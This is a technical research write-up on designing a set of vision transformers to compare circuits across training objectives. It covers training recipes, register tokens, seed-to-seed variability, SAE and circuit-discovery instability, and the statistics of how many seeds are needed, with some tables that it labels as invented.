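On ImageNet-1k, with 300 passes through the data, any augmentation or regularisation helped. ImageNet-21k is about ten times as large, so 30 passes took roughly the same amount of computation. At that length, almost any augmentation or regularisation reduced accuracy in all but the largest models. With 300 passes through ImageNet-21k, it helped more of the models but still hurt the smaller ones. The benefit of a recipe therefore depended on the data, training length and model size.

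Thirty passes through ImageNet-21k amount to about 400 million images, which is also the training length in the zoo's design. At that length, a recipe that suits ViT-L would probably put ViT-S at a disadvantage.

Later recipes changed the effect of size itself. *DeiT III* (2022) is a supervised recipe with long training and strong augmentation, and its comparison table includes ordinary ViTs from an earlier recipe:

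| ImageNet accuracy (%) | ViT-B | ViT-L | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recipe | 84.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT III | 85.7 | 87.0 | +1.3 |

With the earlier recipe, going from ViT-B to ViT-L did not seem to improve accuracy. The comparison is between whole recipes, so it doesn't show which training choice made the difference, and it covers only accuracy, not circuits.

### Recipe choices that could change a circuit

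The studies discussed here don't test whether weight decay, stochastic depth or pooling changes circuits in ViTs, but there are good reasons to expect that each does.

**Stochastic depth** randomly skips layers during training. In AugReg, the probability of skipping a layer increases with depth, up to 10% in the last layer. If that probability starts at zero, nearly half of all training passes through a 12-layer model skip at least one layer. Because the network can't rely on any single late layer being present, it may learn several routes to the same answer. Ablating one route would then do less damage, and circuits might look more spread out.

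**Weight decay** multiplies every weight by (1 − learning rate × decay) at each update. Steiner and colleagues used decay values of 0.03 and 0.1 with a learning rate that peaked at 0.001. At a batch size of 4,096, a model that sees 400 million images gets about 98,000 updates. If the learning rate averages half its peak, a connection whose loss gradient is always zero would shrink to about 23% of its original size with the weaker decay and to less than 1% with the stronger one. Stronger decay might therefore make circuits look sparser by removing connections that did nothing useful.

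**Position encoding** creates its own features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes early features that respond to particular rows, columns or patches, whatever the image shows. If models trained with different objectives also used different types of position encoding, differences between these features could look like effects of the objective.

An ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but another network may learn to manage without it. When Krishna Kumar removed the position embeddings from trained models, accuracy fell almost to chance. Nguyen and colleagues' ViT-Base lost little accuracy when it was trained without them from the start.

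**Pooling** determines where a circuit ends. If the readout comes from the CLS token, the last layer's MLP can affect it only through that token, whereas with average pooling the MLP affects it through all 196 patch tokens. MAE complicates the choice because its loss doesn't use a pooled vector. The simplest solution is to train the models for the other three objectives on CLS, then fit two probes to every model, one on CLS and one on the average of the patch tokens.

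### Tokens that stop describing their patch

Some ViTs use a few patch tokens to store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had roughly ten times the usual norm (vector length). Most were in plain background areas, where a patch resembles its neighbours and overwriting it loses little information.

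The researchers trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information these outliers contain. The classifiers predicted a token's position in the image less accurately from outliers than from normal tokens (22.8% against 41.7%), but they predicted the make of a car much more accurately (85.2% against 10.8%). A patch of empty road could therefore activate features for a car elsewhere in the picture, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network recognises cars by the road.

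Registers are extra learned tokens that the network can store this information in instead, and it discards them at the end. When Darcet and colleagues retrained DeiT III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. One register was enough, though they used four in their main experiments.

Outliers matter for the zoo because they appear in some models but not others. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found them in the small DeiT III and the base-size OpenCLIP, but not in DINO or in the small and base DINOv2 models. In the zoo's size range, outliers might therefore affect the supervised and CLIP circuits but not the DINO circuits. The cause is unclear because these checkpoints differ in data and recipe as well as objective. Darcet and colleagues found that outliers in DINOv2 appeared only after a third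 of training, so a short run might not produce them.

Registers can also be added without retraining the model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in a base-size OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons that were highly active just before the outliers appeared. They added a blank token to the trained model, gave these neurons their highest activation there, and set them to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the new token, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

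Setting the neurons to zero without providing the extra token reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the outliers are part of the computation. This could mislead circuit analysis, because the same few neurons would seem necessary for recognising cats, freight cars and almost everything else, making the circuits for different classes look more alike.

Adding registers after training would mean editing the CLIP models but perhaps not the DINO ones. Training every model in the zoo with four registers would treat them more evenly and add only 2% to the number of tokens. Researchers could still compare what models trained on each objective store in the registers, and *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) already applies SAEs to registers and outliers for a similar purpose. The main drawback is that most public CLIP, DINO and MAE models have no registers, so the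 zoo would resemble them a little less.

### One recipe for all, or equal tuning for each?

Researchers who compare objectives can give them all the same recipe or spend the same effort on tuning each one.

Using one recipe for all models keeps other training settings from changing with the objective. If CLIP and DINO have the same learning rate and weight decay, neither setting can explain a difference between their circuits. But a recipe developed for supervised models may train other models badly, and researchers might then mistake the circuits of a poorly trained DINO for typical DINO circuits.

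Equal tuning avoids this problem and is closer to how people train models, but the settings then vary with the objective. The result also depends on the score used for tuning, since a recipe chosen for accuracy on ImageNet may not be the best one for reading text.

The choice can make a noticeable difference, as these invented probe accuracies show:

| Learning rate | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
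|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 68 | 66 | **67** | 48 |
| 0.001 | **72** | **69** | 63 | 55 |
| 0.003 | 70 | 64 | 40 | **58** |

The best shared rate is 0.001, because it keeps every objective within 4 points of its own best result. At that rate, the supervised model leads DINO by 9 points, but the lead is only 5 points when each model is tuned separately (the bold values).

A reasonable compromise is to fix the architecture, batch size and schedule, and tune only the learning rate and weight decay. Trying three values of each for every objective at both model sizes would take 72 short runs. At 40 million images each, these would process about as many images in total as seven full runs. Short runs may not find the best settings for long ones, but this limitation applies to every objective.

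The makers should publish their rule for choosing settings before training starts. Probe accuracy on held-out images from both data sources is a suitable score, because the main circuit readout is also a probe. The makers shouldn't choose settings by looking at circuits, since they could then pick whichever recipe gave the most striking difference.

Weight decay needs a stricter rule because it may affect weak connections. The makers could keep one shared value unless another improves accuracy by more than about two points. A smaller gain could easily be due to the seed.

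They should also train all four objectives with the shared recipe in one combination of data, patch size and scale. With three seeds each, this adds 12 models. If CLIP and DINO differ by about as much with the shared recipe as with their tuned settings, those settings probably aren't the cause of the difference.

### What to vary and what to freeze

| Choice | Treatment in the zoo |
|---|---|
| Stochastic depth | factor with two levels: off, or up to 10% |
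| Learning rate, weight decay | tuned by the rule above |
| Pooling | CLS in training where the loss needs a summary vector, both probes afterwards |
| Registers | four in every model |
| Position encoding | the same learned embeddings in every model |
| Dropout | off |
| Optimiser, schedule, batch size | the same in every model |

Stochastic depth is the best candidate for the recipe factor because it means the same thing for every objective and could plausibly change circuits. Pooling might have a larger effect, but the zoo's designers couldn't cross it with MAE.

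Researchers could test this choice on the AugReg models before training anything. For each size and dataset, the 28 recipes form 14 pairs that differ only in whether regularisation was on. Researchers could trace the same circuits in each pair and average the differences, which would reduce the influence of chance in any one model. The test would be imperfect because AugReg always switched dropout and stochastic depth on together and trained models only with labels. But if the circuits hardly differed, the makers could reasonably leave stochastic depth off and reduce the grid from 64 combinations to 32.

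## How much do models differ when only the seed changes?

A comparison of training objectives is hard to interpret without a seed baseline, which is the similarity between models trained identically except for the seed. Suppose the cat circuits of a CLIP model and a DINO model share 40% of their features. If two CLIP models with different seeds share 80%, the objective probably matters. If they share only 45%, most of the difference would have appeared without changing the objective.

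No published study appears to measure how much ViT circuits vary between seeds under two or more training objectives. The closest evidence comes from older work on convolutional networks, measurements of ViTs that don't involve circuits, and studies of language models.

### Where the randomness comes from

| Source | What it affects | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | the starting point of every layer | save the starting weights and load them into each run |
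| Data order | which images share a batch, and when | save the list of image numbers for each pass |
| Augmentation | crops, colour changes, choice of caption | compute each draw from a seed, the image's number and the pass |
| Random parts of the objective or recipe | MAE's masks, skipped layers | use a separate random number generator |
| Hardware | rounding errors in long sums | use deterministic settings on identical machines and software |

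One seed usually controls the first four sources. If each source has its own seed, a zoo's makers can vary one and fix the others. For example, they could train three CLIP models from the same initial weights with different data orders, and three more with the same data order and different initial weights. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of experiment, with either the initial weights or the batch order fixed.

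Hardware can make two runs differ even if every seed is the same. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and may add them in a different order each time, which can change the rounded result. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

Tiny differences can grow during training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights made networks disagree as much as changing the seed did. Jordan confirmed the result, although it depended on the length of training.

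This may help explain why earlier studies disagree about which source matters most. Of the three that Jordan cites, two found that initial weights had more effect than data order, and one found the opposite. If a single bit is enough to produce the full variation, the effects of the sources aren't additive, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributes.

For most of the zoo, a new seed should change all the random choices at once. In one cell, the makers could vary each choice separately and also train one of the models twice with the same seeds. If the two copies differed as much as models with different seeds, rerunning a training script would not recreate a lost checkpoint.

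All four objectives use the same backbone, so the makers could also start one model per objective from the same initial weights. This requires no extra resources and might remove some chance differences between objectives, but the single-bit result suggests that the benefit may disappear during a long run.

### Accuracy is fairly stable

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained a small convolutional network with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Jordan later trained a similar network 60,000 times. Picard also fine-tuned a pretrained DINO ViT on ImageNet with 50 seeds.

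| Experiment | Runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Highest minus lowest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.82 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Jordan, CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Picard, fine-tuned DINO ViT, ImageNet | 50 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The gap between the best and worst run tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is better for comparison. Picard warns that a lucky seed can look like a real improvement, since researchers often treat a gain of half a point on ImageNet as significant.

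The ViT result probably understates the variation in a zoo, because all 50 runs started from the same pretrained backbone. Falk and colleagues' five supervised ViTs, which differed in seed from the start, spanned 2.4 points.

Jordan argues that much of the variation in test accuracy isn't a real difference in quality. Two networks may be equally accurate over all possible images but make mistakes on different ones, so one will do better on a particular test set by luck. For a test set of n images, the expected variance between runs is approximately

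variance on the test set ≈ real variance + (average variance for a single image) / n

In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points across runs. Luck with the test images alone would produce 0.145 points, which leaves √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, for real differences between runs. A simpler check supports this. Jordan split the test set in half and selected the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points more accurate than average.

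This conclusion applies to networks that have finished training. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and Jordan estimates that real differences accounted for 0.52. Some of the zoo's models, especially the MAE ones, may still be improving when training stops at 400 million images, so they could differ more than fully trained networks do.

The training recipe also affects how much models vary between seeds. Jordan reduced accuracy to about 87.5% in two ways, by removing augmentation and by removing 80% of the training images. The runs without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance as the runs with fewer images. The zoo's makers should measure a seed baseline for each objective, because CLIP's may be wrong for DINO.

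Jordan's correction also works for other measurements that average over test images, such as how much of its cat score a model loses without its fur features. It doesn't work for the list of features in a circuit, because that list isn't an average.

### Equal accuracy can hide different features

As the example of freight cars and graffiti showed, equally accurate networks can rely on different features.

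Jordan's results on other images are consistent with such hidden differences. Among 1,000 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. This may be because some seeds lead networks to rely more on texture, which drawings mostly lack, but Jordan didn't test this and describes the cause as unknown.

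In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared individual units across four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet from different initial weights. All four networks had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers paired each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Average correlations were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers.

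Two networks can hold the same information even when a unit in one has no close match in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces and another five. Matching the units one to one would leave one of the six without a good partner, even if both networks represent faces equally well. Circuits could differ in size for the same reason. Picard notes that Mehrer and colleagues (2020) showed that random factors in training make networks measurably different.

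Even a high similarity between whole layers can be misleading. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two convolutional networks from different initial weights. The networks' representations of ordinary images had a CKA similarity of 0.967. The researchers then started from random pixels and generated images that the first network represented almost identically to real photographs. If the second network had worked the same way, it would also have represented each generated image much like the matching photograph, with a similarity score near 1. The score was about 0.6, whichever network they used to generate the images.

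These earlier results are all on convolutional networks and may not apply to ViTs. But a proof about a simple transformer shows why the loss can't guarantee a particular internal solution. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studies a network with one attention layer that has to classify a single object among random background values. One set of its weights depends on a number α, and every α above 0 or at most −1 gives exactly the same optimal outputs.

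The internal tokens nevertheless differ. Applying the output layer to each patch separately gives a score for how strongly that patch indicates the correct class. The object's patch scores higher than the background on average when α is positive, and lower when α is −1 or less. Training could end at either solution with the same loss.

### The closest measurements in ViTs

Schaffer and colleagues also tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small 12-layer ViTs on artificial images, each with a small random patch as the object on a noise background. They used 66 supervised and 81 contrastive settings, with three seeds per setting. The contrastive models matched images to vectors that stood in for captions.

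A model counted as aligned if the object's patches scored higher than the background in at least two-thirds of images, and as inverted if this happened in less than one-third. Models that differed only in seed sometimes fell into different categories, although they performed similarly on their tasks.

Among public models, the share was 98.4% for a supervised ViT-B/16 and 2.0% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since every public contrastive model tested was inverted. But in the artificial experiments, both objectives produced both outcomes, depending largely on how strongly the object stood out from the background. The data may therefore explain part of the difference between the public models, even though comparing those models alone would suggest a simple effect of the objective.

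This is the closest thing to a seed baseline for ViTs trained under two objectives, but it doesn't fully meet a zoo's needs. The images were artificial and only 20 pixels wide, and scoring patches separately doesn't show which features or connections the model uses.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that runs differing only in seed developed visibly different internal representations early in pretraining, and that the differences persisted. The evidence is a set of pictures, but it is another reason not to count models as separate seeds when they branch from one run late in training.

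### What language models suggest

Language-model researchers have released larger sets of repeated models. MultiBERTs contains 25 BERT-base models trained with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine new seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original Pythia models, these 45 runs give ten seeds per size, with 154 checkpoints from each run.

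Models of the same size trained with different seeds generally had similar accuracy, but their individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model were clear outliers among the 50 runs. Both had unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in their training loss. Outliers are harder to recognise among three seeds than among ten, so a zoo should save every loss curve. The makers should also decide which runs count as failures before they trace any circuits, or they might exclude a model because its circuit looks odd.

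PolyPythias can't separate the effects of initial weights and data order, because each new seed changed both. The seed also changed how documents were joined into training sequences, so the sequences themselves differed as well as their order. An image model zoo avoids the second problem because each image stays intact.

Individual neurons vary even more across seeds than answers do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) reports that only a small share of neurons recur across GPT-2 models with different seeds.

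### The measuring tools have seeds too

Training an SAE also involves random choices, so two SAEs can learn different features from the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counted how many features had a match in a second SAE of the same size trained with a different seed.

| Features in the SAE | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
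| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The largest SAE had the lowest share of matching features but the most matches in total. It also allowed twice as many features to be active at once as the other two, so its size may not be the only reason for the lower share.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that large SAEs shared only about 30% of their features, according to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They paired features one to one and counted a match when the cosine similarity was above 0.7. With the same rule, the later paper got an average of 93.3% for an SAE with 15 features. These percentages depend on dictionary size and the matching rule, so a zoo can't use them as standard values.

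The choice of images adds more variation. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their circuit extraction with 20 samples of images per class, only 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. Connections from attention heads were the least stable in both CLIP and the supervised ViT. Circuits became steadily more similar as the samples grew from 8 images to 128, so larger samples should reduce this variation.

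Selecting a circuit can turn small differences in scores into large differences in structure. If a feature needs an importance of at least 0.50 to enter the circuit, one that scores 0.51 on one sample and 0.49 on another will be in only one of the two circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes this problem in EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that needed larger circuits than Vi-CD. In GPT-2, a connection's importance varied from input to input even when the researchers measured its effect exactly, so a better approximation wouldn't remove all the instability.

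A better method may still reduce this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, an alternative to EAP-IG whose circuits were at least as stable across samples and about equally faithful. The paper tested CEAP on GPT-2 and Pythia models, not ViTs. It also found that differently worded versions of a task activated different circuits, which suggests that mixing sketches and photographs of cats in one sample could produce a mixture of two circuits.

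Unstable circuits can still contain useful information. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several choices in circuit discovery in GPT-2, including the seed, the type of ablation and the size threshold. The discovered circuits scored 0.27 on a measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The discovered circuits were therefore more consistent than chance, but a single one would be a poor summary of the model.

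### Separating the three kinds of variation

A nested design can separate the variation in circuits due to the model, the SAE and the image sample. For each objective in one cell, the zoo's makers could train three models with different seeds, train two SAEs with different seeds on each model, and use each SAE to extract one circuit per class from each of three image samples. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 circuits per class for each objective.

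The overlap between these circuits shows how much each step adds. The numbers below are invented.

| Circuits compared | Feature overlap, corrected for chance |
|---|---|
| one CLIP model, same SAE, different images | 0.80 |
| one CLIP model, different SAEs | 0.65 |
| two CLIP models with different seeds | 0.50 |
| CLIP and DINO | 0.45 |

An overlap of 0.45 between CLIP and DINO is close to the 0.50 between two CLIP models that differ only in seed. The researchers should also compare DINO models with each other. If their overlap were 0.40, CLIP and DINO circuits would differ no more than circuits from two DINO models. To keep the rows comparable, the researchers could match features across SAEs by correlating their activations on the same images, much as Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched units.

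For measurements that give one number per circuit, the researchers can estimate the three variances by subtraction. Suppose they measure reliance on fur in percentage points and find these variances:

- 9 between image samples with the same SAE
- 19 between the averages of SAEs for the same model
- 45.5 between the averages of models

Each SAE's average still contains a third of the image variance, because it comes from three samples. Each model's average contains half of the variance between SAE averages, because it comes from two SAEs. Therefore

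images: 9

dictionary: 19 − 9/3 = 16

model: 45.5 − 19/2 = 36

The standard deviations are 3 points for the images, 4 for the dictionary and 6 for the model. With one SAE and one image sample per model, the total variance would be 36 + 16 + 9 = 61, or a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Attributing all of this to the model's seed would overestimate its effect. With only three models, these estimates would be rough, and subtraction can give a negative variance estimate, which researchers usually treat as zero.

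As with fine-tuned models, more dictionaries can't replace more seeds. In this example, the average over the three models has a standard error of √(45.5/3), or 3.9 points. With six SAEs on one model, the standard error would be √(36 + 16/6 + 9/18), or 6.3 points.

Models that share a joint dictionary also share its seed. If that seed happens to produce a poor set of fur features, every model's circuit may be affected, and adding models won't average out the error. The zoo's makers should train at least two joint dictionaries with different seeds and check whether they give the same ranking of objectives. They should also use the same image samples for every model, so that an unusual set of cat photographs doesn't affect only one objective.

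Falk and colleagues' pretrained models include several seeds for both supervised classification and SimCLR. If the relevant checkpoints are available, researchers might be able to trace circuits in them and get a rough first estimate of how much circuits vary between seeds under each objective, without training new ViTs. However, the two groups also differ in batch size.

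## How many seeds are needed to detect an effect of the objective?

The answer depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between models that differ only in seed. Suppose researchers measure how much of its cat score each model loses without fur features. A simple model of one such measurement is

measurement = mean + objective effect + seed deviation + measuring error

The mean is the average over all objectives. For example, the objective effect for DINO is how far the average DINO model is from that mean, and the seed deviation is how far one DINO model is from the average DINO model. The measurement error is the part that would change if researchers trained another SAE on the same model or used different cat photographs.

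With n models per objective and r measurements of each model, the difference between the averages of two objectives has the variance

2 × (σₛ² + σₑ² / r) / n

where σₛ² is the variance of the seed deviation and σₑ² that of the measuring error. As in the previous section, extra SAEs or images reduce only the second term in the brackets. The previous section's invented variances were 36 for the seed and 16 + 9 = 25 for the SAE and the images. With three models per objective, measured once each, the difference has a standard error of 6.4 points. Measuring those models perfectly would reduce it to 4.9, but training six models per objective and measuring each one once would reduce it to 4.5.

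### From the size of an effect to a number of seeds

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the objective has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real, and 80% is a common target.

If σ is the standard deviation of one model's measurement, the difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To do so in 80% of experiments, the true effect δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

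δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the rule of thumb

n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

This assumes that σ is known. With only a few models, researchers have to estimate it from the same data, so the t-test uses a higher threshold. The correction adds about one seed per objective when σ/δ is large and two when it is small.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Seeds per objective, rule of thumb | Seeds per objective, t-test | Power with 3 seeds |
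|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 8% |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 46% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 78% |

In the fur example at the start, three CLIP models had a standard deviation of 8 points. With that spread, detecting the 20-point effect on web images would take 4 seeds per objective, and detecting the 10-point effect on ImageNet would take 12. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about twice as many seeds per cell, because it combines four averages instead of two.

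In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two variants of a reinforcement learning algorithm that differed by about 1.2 standard deviations. They calculated that a one-sided test would miss a difference of this size 51% of the time with five seeds per variant and 19% of the time with ten. A two-sided test would need slightly more seeds. In their comparison, the p-value was 0.1 with five seeds and 0.0037 with ten. Using few seeds can also produce false positives. In another of their examples, two sets of five runs of the same algorithm gave a p-value of 0.031.

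Choosing the number of seeds requires an estimate of σ before the main experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, because small pilots tend to underestimate σ. In their simulation, a pilot of five runs could easily underestimate σ by 40%, which would lead researchers to choose 7 seeds when they needed 17.

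A pilot of 20 ViTs per objective would probably take more compute than the comparison itself. Pooling the variation between seeds across all four objectives would take less. With three seeds per objective, pooling raises the power to detect a difference of two standard deviations between any two objectives from 46% to about 57%. It assumes that the variation between seeds is the same for all objectives, which may be wrong, since Jordan found that the recipe affects this variation.

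### Why three seeds can't give a significant permutation test

The t-test also assumes that seed deviations roughly follow a bell curve, and three models are too few to check this. A permutation test does not need this assumption. If the objective has no effect, the labels "CLIP" and "DINO" are arbitrary, so researchers can reassign them in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

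With three models per objective, there are 20 ways to assign the two objective labels to the six models. Even if every DINO model relies on fur more than every CLIP model, swapping the two labels gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20.

| Seeds per objective | Possible labelings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
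| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Matched cells can lower the smallest p-value a permutation test can reach. If the zoo has three CLIP and three DINO models trained on web images, and three of each trained on ImageNet, researchers can shuffle the CLIP and DINO labels separately within each dataset. That gives 20 × 20 = 400 labelings and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.005. But the test averages the effect over both datasets, so it could miss an effect that changes direction between them.

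### Twenty models make 190 pairs but only 20 independent units

Feature overlap is measured between pairs of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, but each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model can shift 19 values at once. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes the same problem in neuroscience, where pairwise dissimilarities violate the independence that many tests assume.

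The table shows invented overlaps between the cat circuits of six models from one cell, with three seeds for each objective.

| | CLIP 1 | CLIP 2 | CLIP 3 | DINO 1 | DINO 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP 2 | 0.52 | | | | |
| CLIP 3 | 0.46 | 0.50 | | | |
| DINO 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.38 | | |
| DINO 2 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.45 | |
| DINO 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Overlap averages 0.46 across the six pairs with the same objective and 0.38 across the nine mixed pairs. An ordinary t-test on the 15 pairs gives a p-value of about 0.002, which would be strong evidence that the objective matters if the pairs were independent.

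The right test shuffles the models' labels and leaves the overlaps as they are. Six models can form two groups of three in ten ways, because swapping the names of the groups doesn't change which pairs are together. For each grouping, researchers subtract the average overlap between groups from the average overlap within groups. The true grouping gives a difference of 0.08, and none of the other nine reaches 0.01. The p-value is therefore 1/10, the lowest this test can give with two groups of three models.

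A second matched cell with an equally clear result would give 10 × 10 = 100 combinations and a p-value of 0.01. Researchers should shuffle labels only within a cell and compare only models from the same cell. Otherwise, they could attribute low overlap to the objective when it comes from training one model on web images and the other on ImageNet.

### Repeats help less when they share a choice

The formula at the start of this section assumes that the models are independent. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the variance of an average over k runs that all share some fixed choice, such as one set of hyperparameters:

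V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

V is the variance of a single run, and ρ is the average correlation between runs that share the choice. With V = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the standard error is 10 points for one run, 6 for five and 4.9 for twenty. Adding more runs cannot reduce it below about 4.5.

One study measured the sources of variation in five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and two language tasks. It changed one source at a time and trained 200 models for most sources. The choice of training and test examples produced the most variance. Initial weights usually produced less than half as much, about the same as data order or hyperparameter tuning.

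They then compared ways of using up to 100 runs. When only the initial weights changed, the average was at best about as precise as the average of two fully independent repeats. When everything except the hyperparameters changed, it was as precise as the average of 2 to 100 independent repeats, depending on the task. This second approach took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for tuning the hyperparameters again in every repeat. These results concern accuracy in small or fine-tuned networks, so the proportions may differ for circuits in pretrained ViTs.

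This supports letting each new seed change all the random choices in training. If a zoo's makers train a separate SAE for each model, they should also give each SAE its own seed. Tuning is harder to repeat, but if they tune DINO only once and happen to choose an unusual learning rate, every DINO model will share it, and adding seeds won't reveal the problem. Training a few models with the second-best settings would give a rough idea of how much the choice of settings matters.

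Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend using the same seeds for both methods, so that researchers can compare results in pairs and cancel shared variation. But with paired results, a permutation test can swap labels only within a pair. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 labelings, which raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.008 to 0.06. Pairing CLIP and DINO models that started from the same weights is therefore worthwhile only if their results turn out to be clearly correlated, or if there are at least six pairs.

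They count a difference as meaningful if one method beats the other in at least 75% of paired runs. If the results are normally distributed, that is an effect of about one standard deviation, and detecting it with 95% power takes 29 runs of each method. A zoo could reasonably be too small to detect weaker effects, because someone who compares one CLIP checkpoint with one DINO checkpoint would often find the opposite difference. With an effect of two standard deviations, the same comparison would give the right order about 92% of the time.

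### Uncertainty from the images

If researchers trace circuits in every model with the same photographs, the variation between seeds doesn't show how much the result depends on those photographs. An unusual set of cat photographs could shift the results for all the CLIP models in the same direction.

This uncertainty can be much larger than the variation between seeds. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used human brain scans to compare how small convolutional networks and brains represent 720 images. The networks were trained with one of four learning rules or left untrained, with five seeds per condition.

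In IT, a late visual area, the standard deviation between seeds was between 0.0005 and 0.0020. All five networks trained with backpropagation matched the brain data better than all five untrained ones, so a permutation test on the seeds alone would give p = 0.008. But when Leutenegger bootstrapped over images, the 95% interval for the untrained networks minus the backpropagation networks ran from −0.014 to 0.004, so even the direction of the difference was uncertain. The standard error from the images was more than three times the one from the seeds. That ratio could be quite different for circuits, because the scans were noisy and came from only three people.

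*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) resamples models and test examples together. It compares two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 models for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.005 when only the models were resampled, 0.053 when only the occupations were, and 0.132 when both were. If a model has several measurements, such as those from different SAEs, the method averages them first, so the model still counts as one unit.

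This method works better with 25 models than with five. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrapping over fewer than 20 runs, because small samples produced false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Researchers with few seeds could bootstrap only the images and estimate the standard error from the seeds in the usual way. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If each is 2 points, the combined standard error is 2.8 points. A 5-point difference between CLIP and DINO would be 2.5 times either standard error alone but only 1.8 times the combined one, so it wouldn't be significant.

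Quadrupling the number of images halves image uncertainty without any new training, so it takes much less compute to reduce than seed uncertainty. Once image uncertainty is a third of the standard error from the seeds, it increases the total standard error by only about 5%, so adding more images helps little.

### Testing many circuits at once

Fifty classes, three measurements per circuit and six pairs of objectives make 900 tests. If the objective had no effect on any measurement, about 45 of them would still be significant at the 5% level.

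The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the rule of thumb rises from 16 × (σ/δ)² to about 27 × (σ/δ)². With five seeds per objective, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is about 0.008, so no result can be significant after correction for more than six tests.

A permutation test can instead treat all the circuits together. For each labeling, researchers divide each circuit's difference by its standard error and record the largest result. They compare the largest result under the true labels with these values. With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, whether there are ten circuits or a thousand. However, an effect must be larger to be detected among a thousand circuits than among ten.

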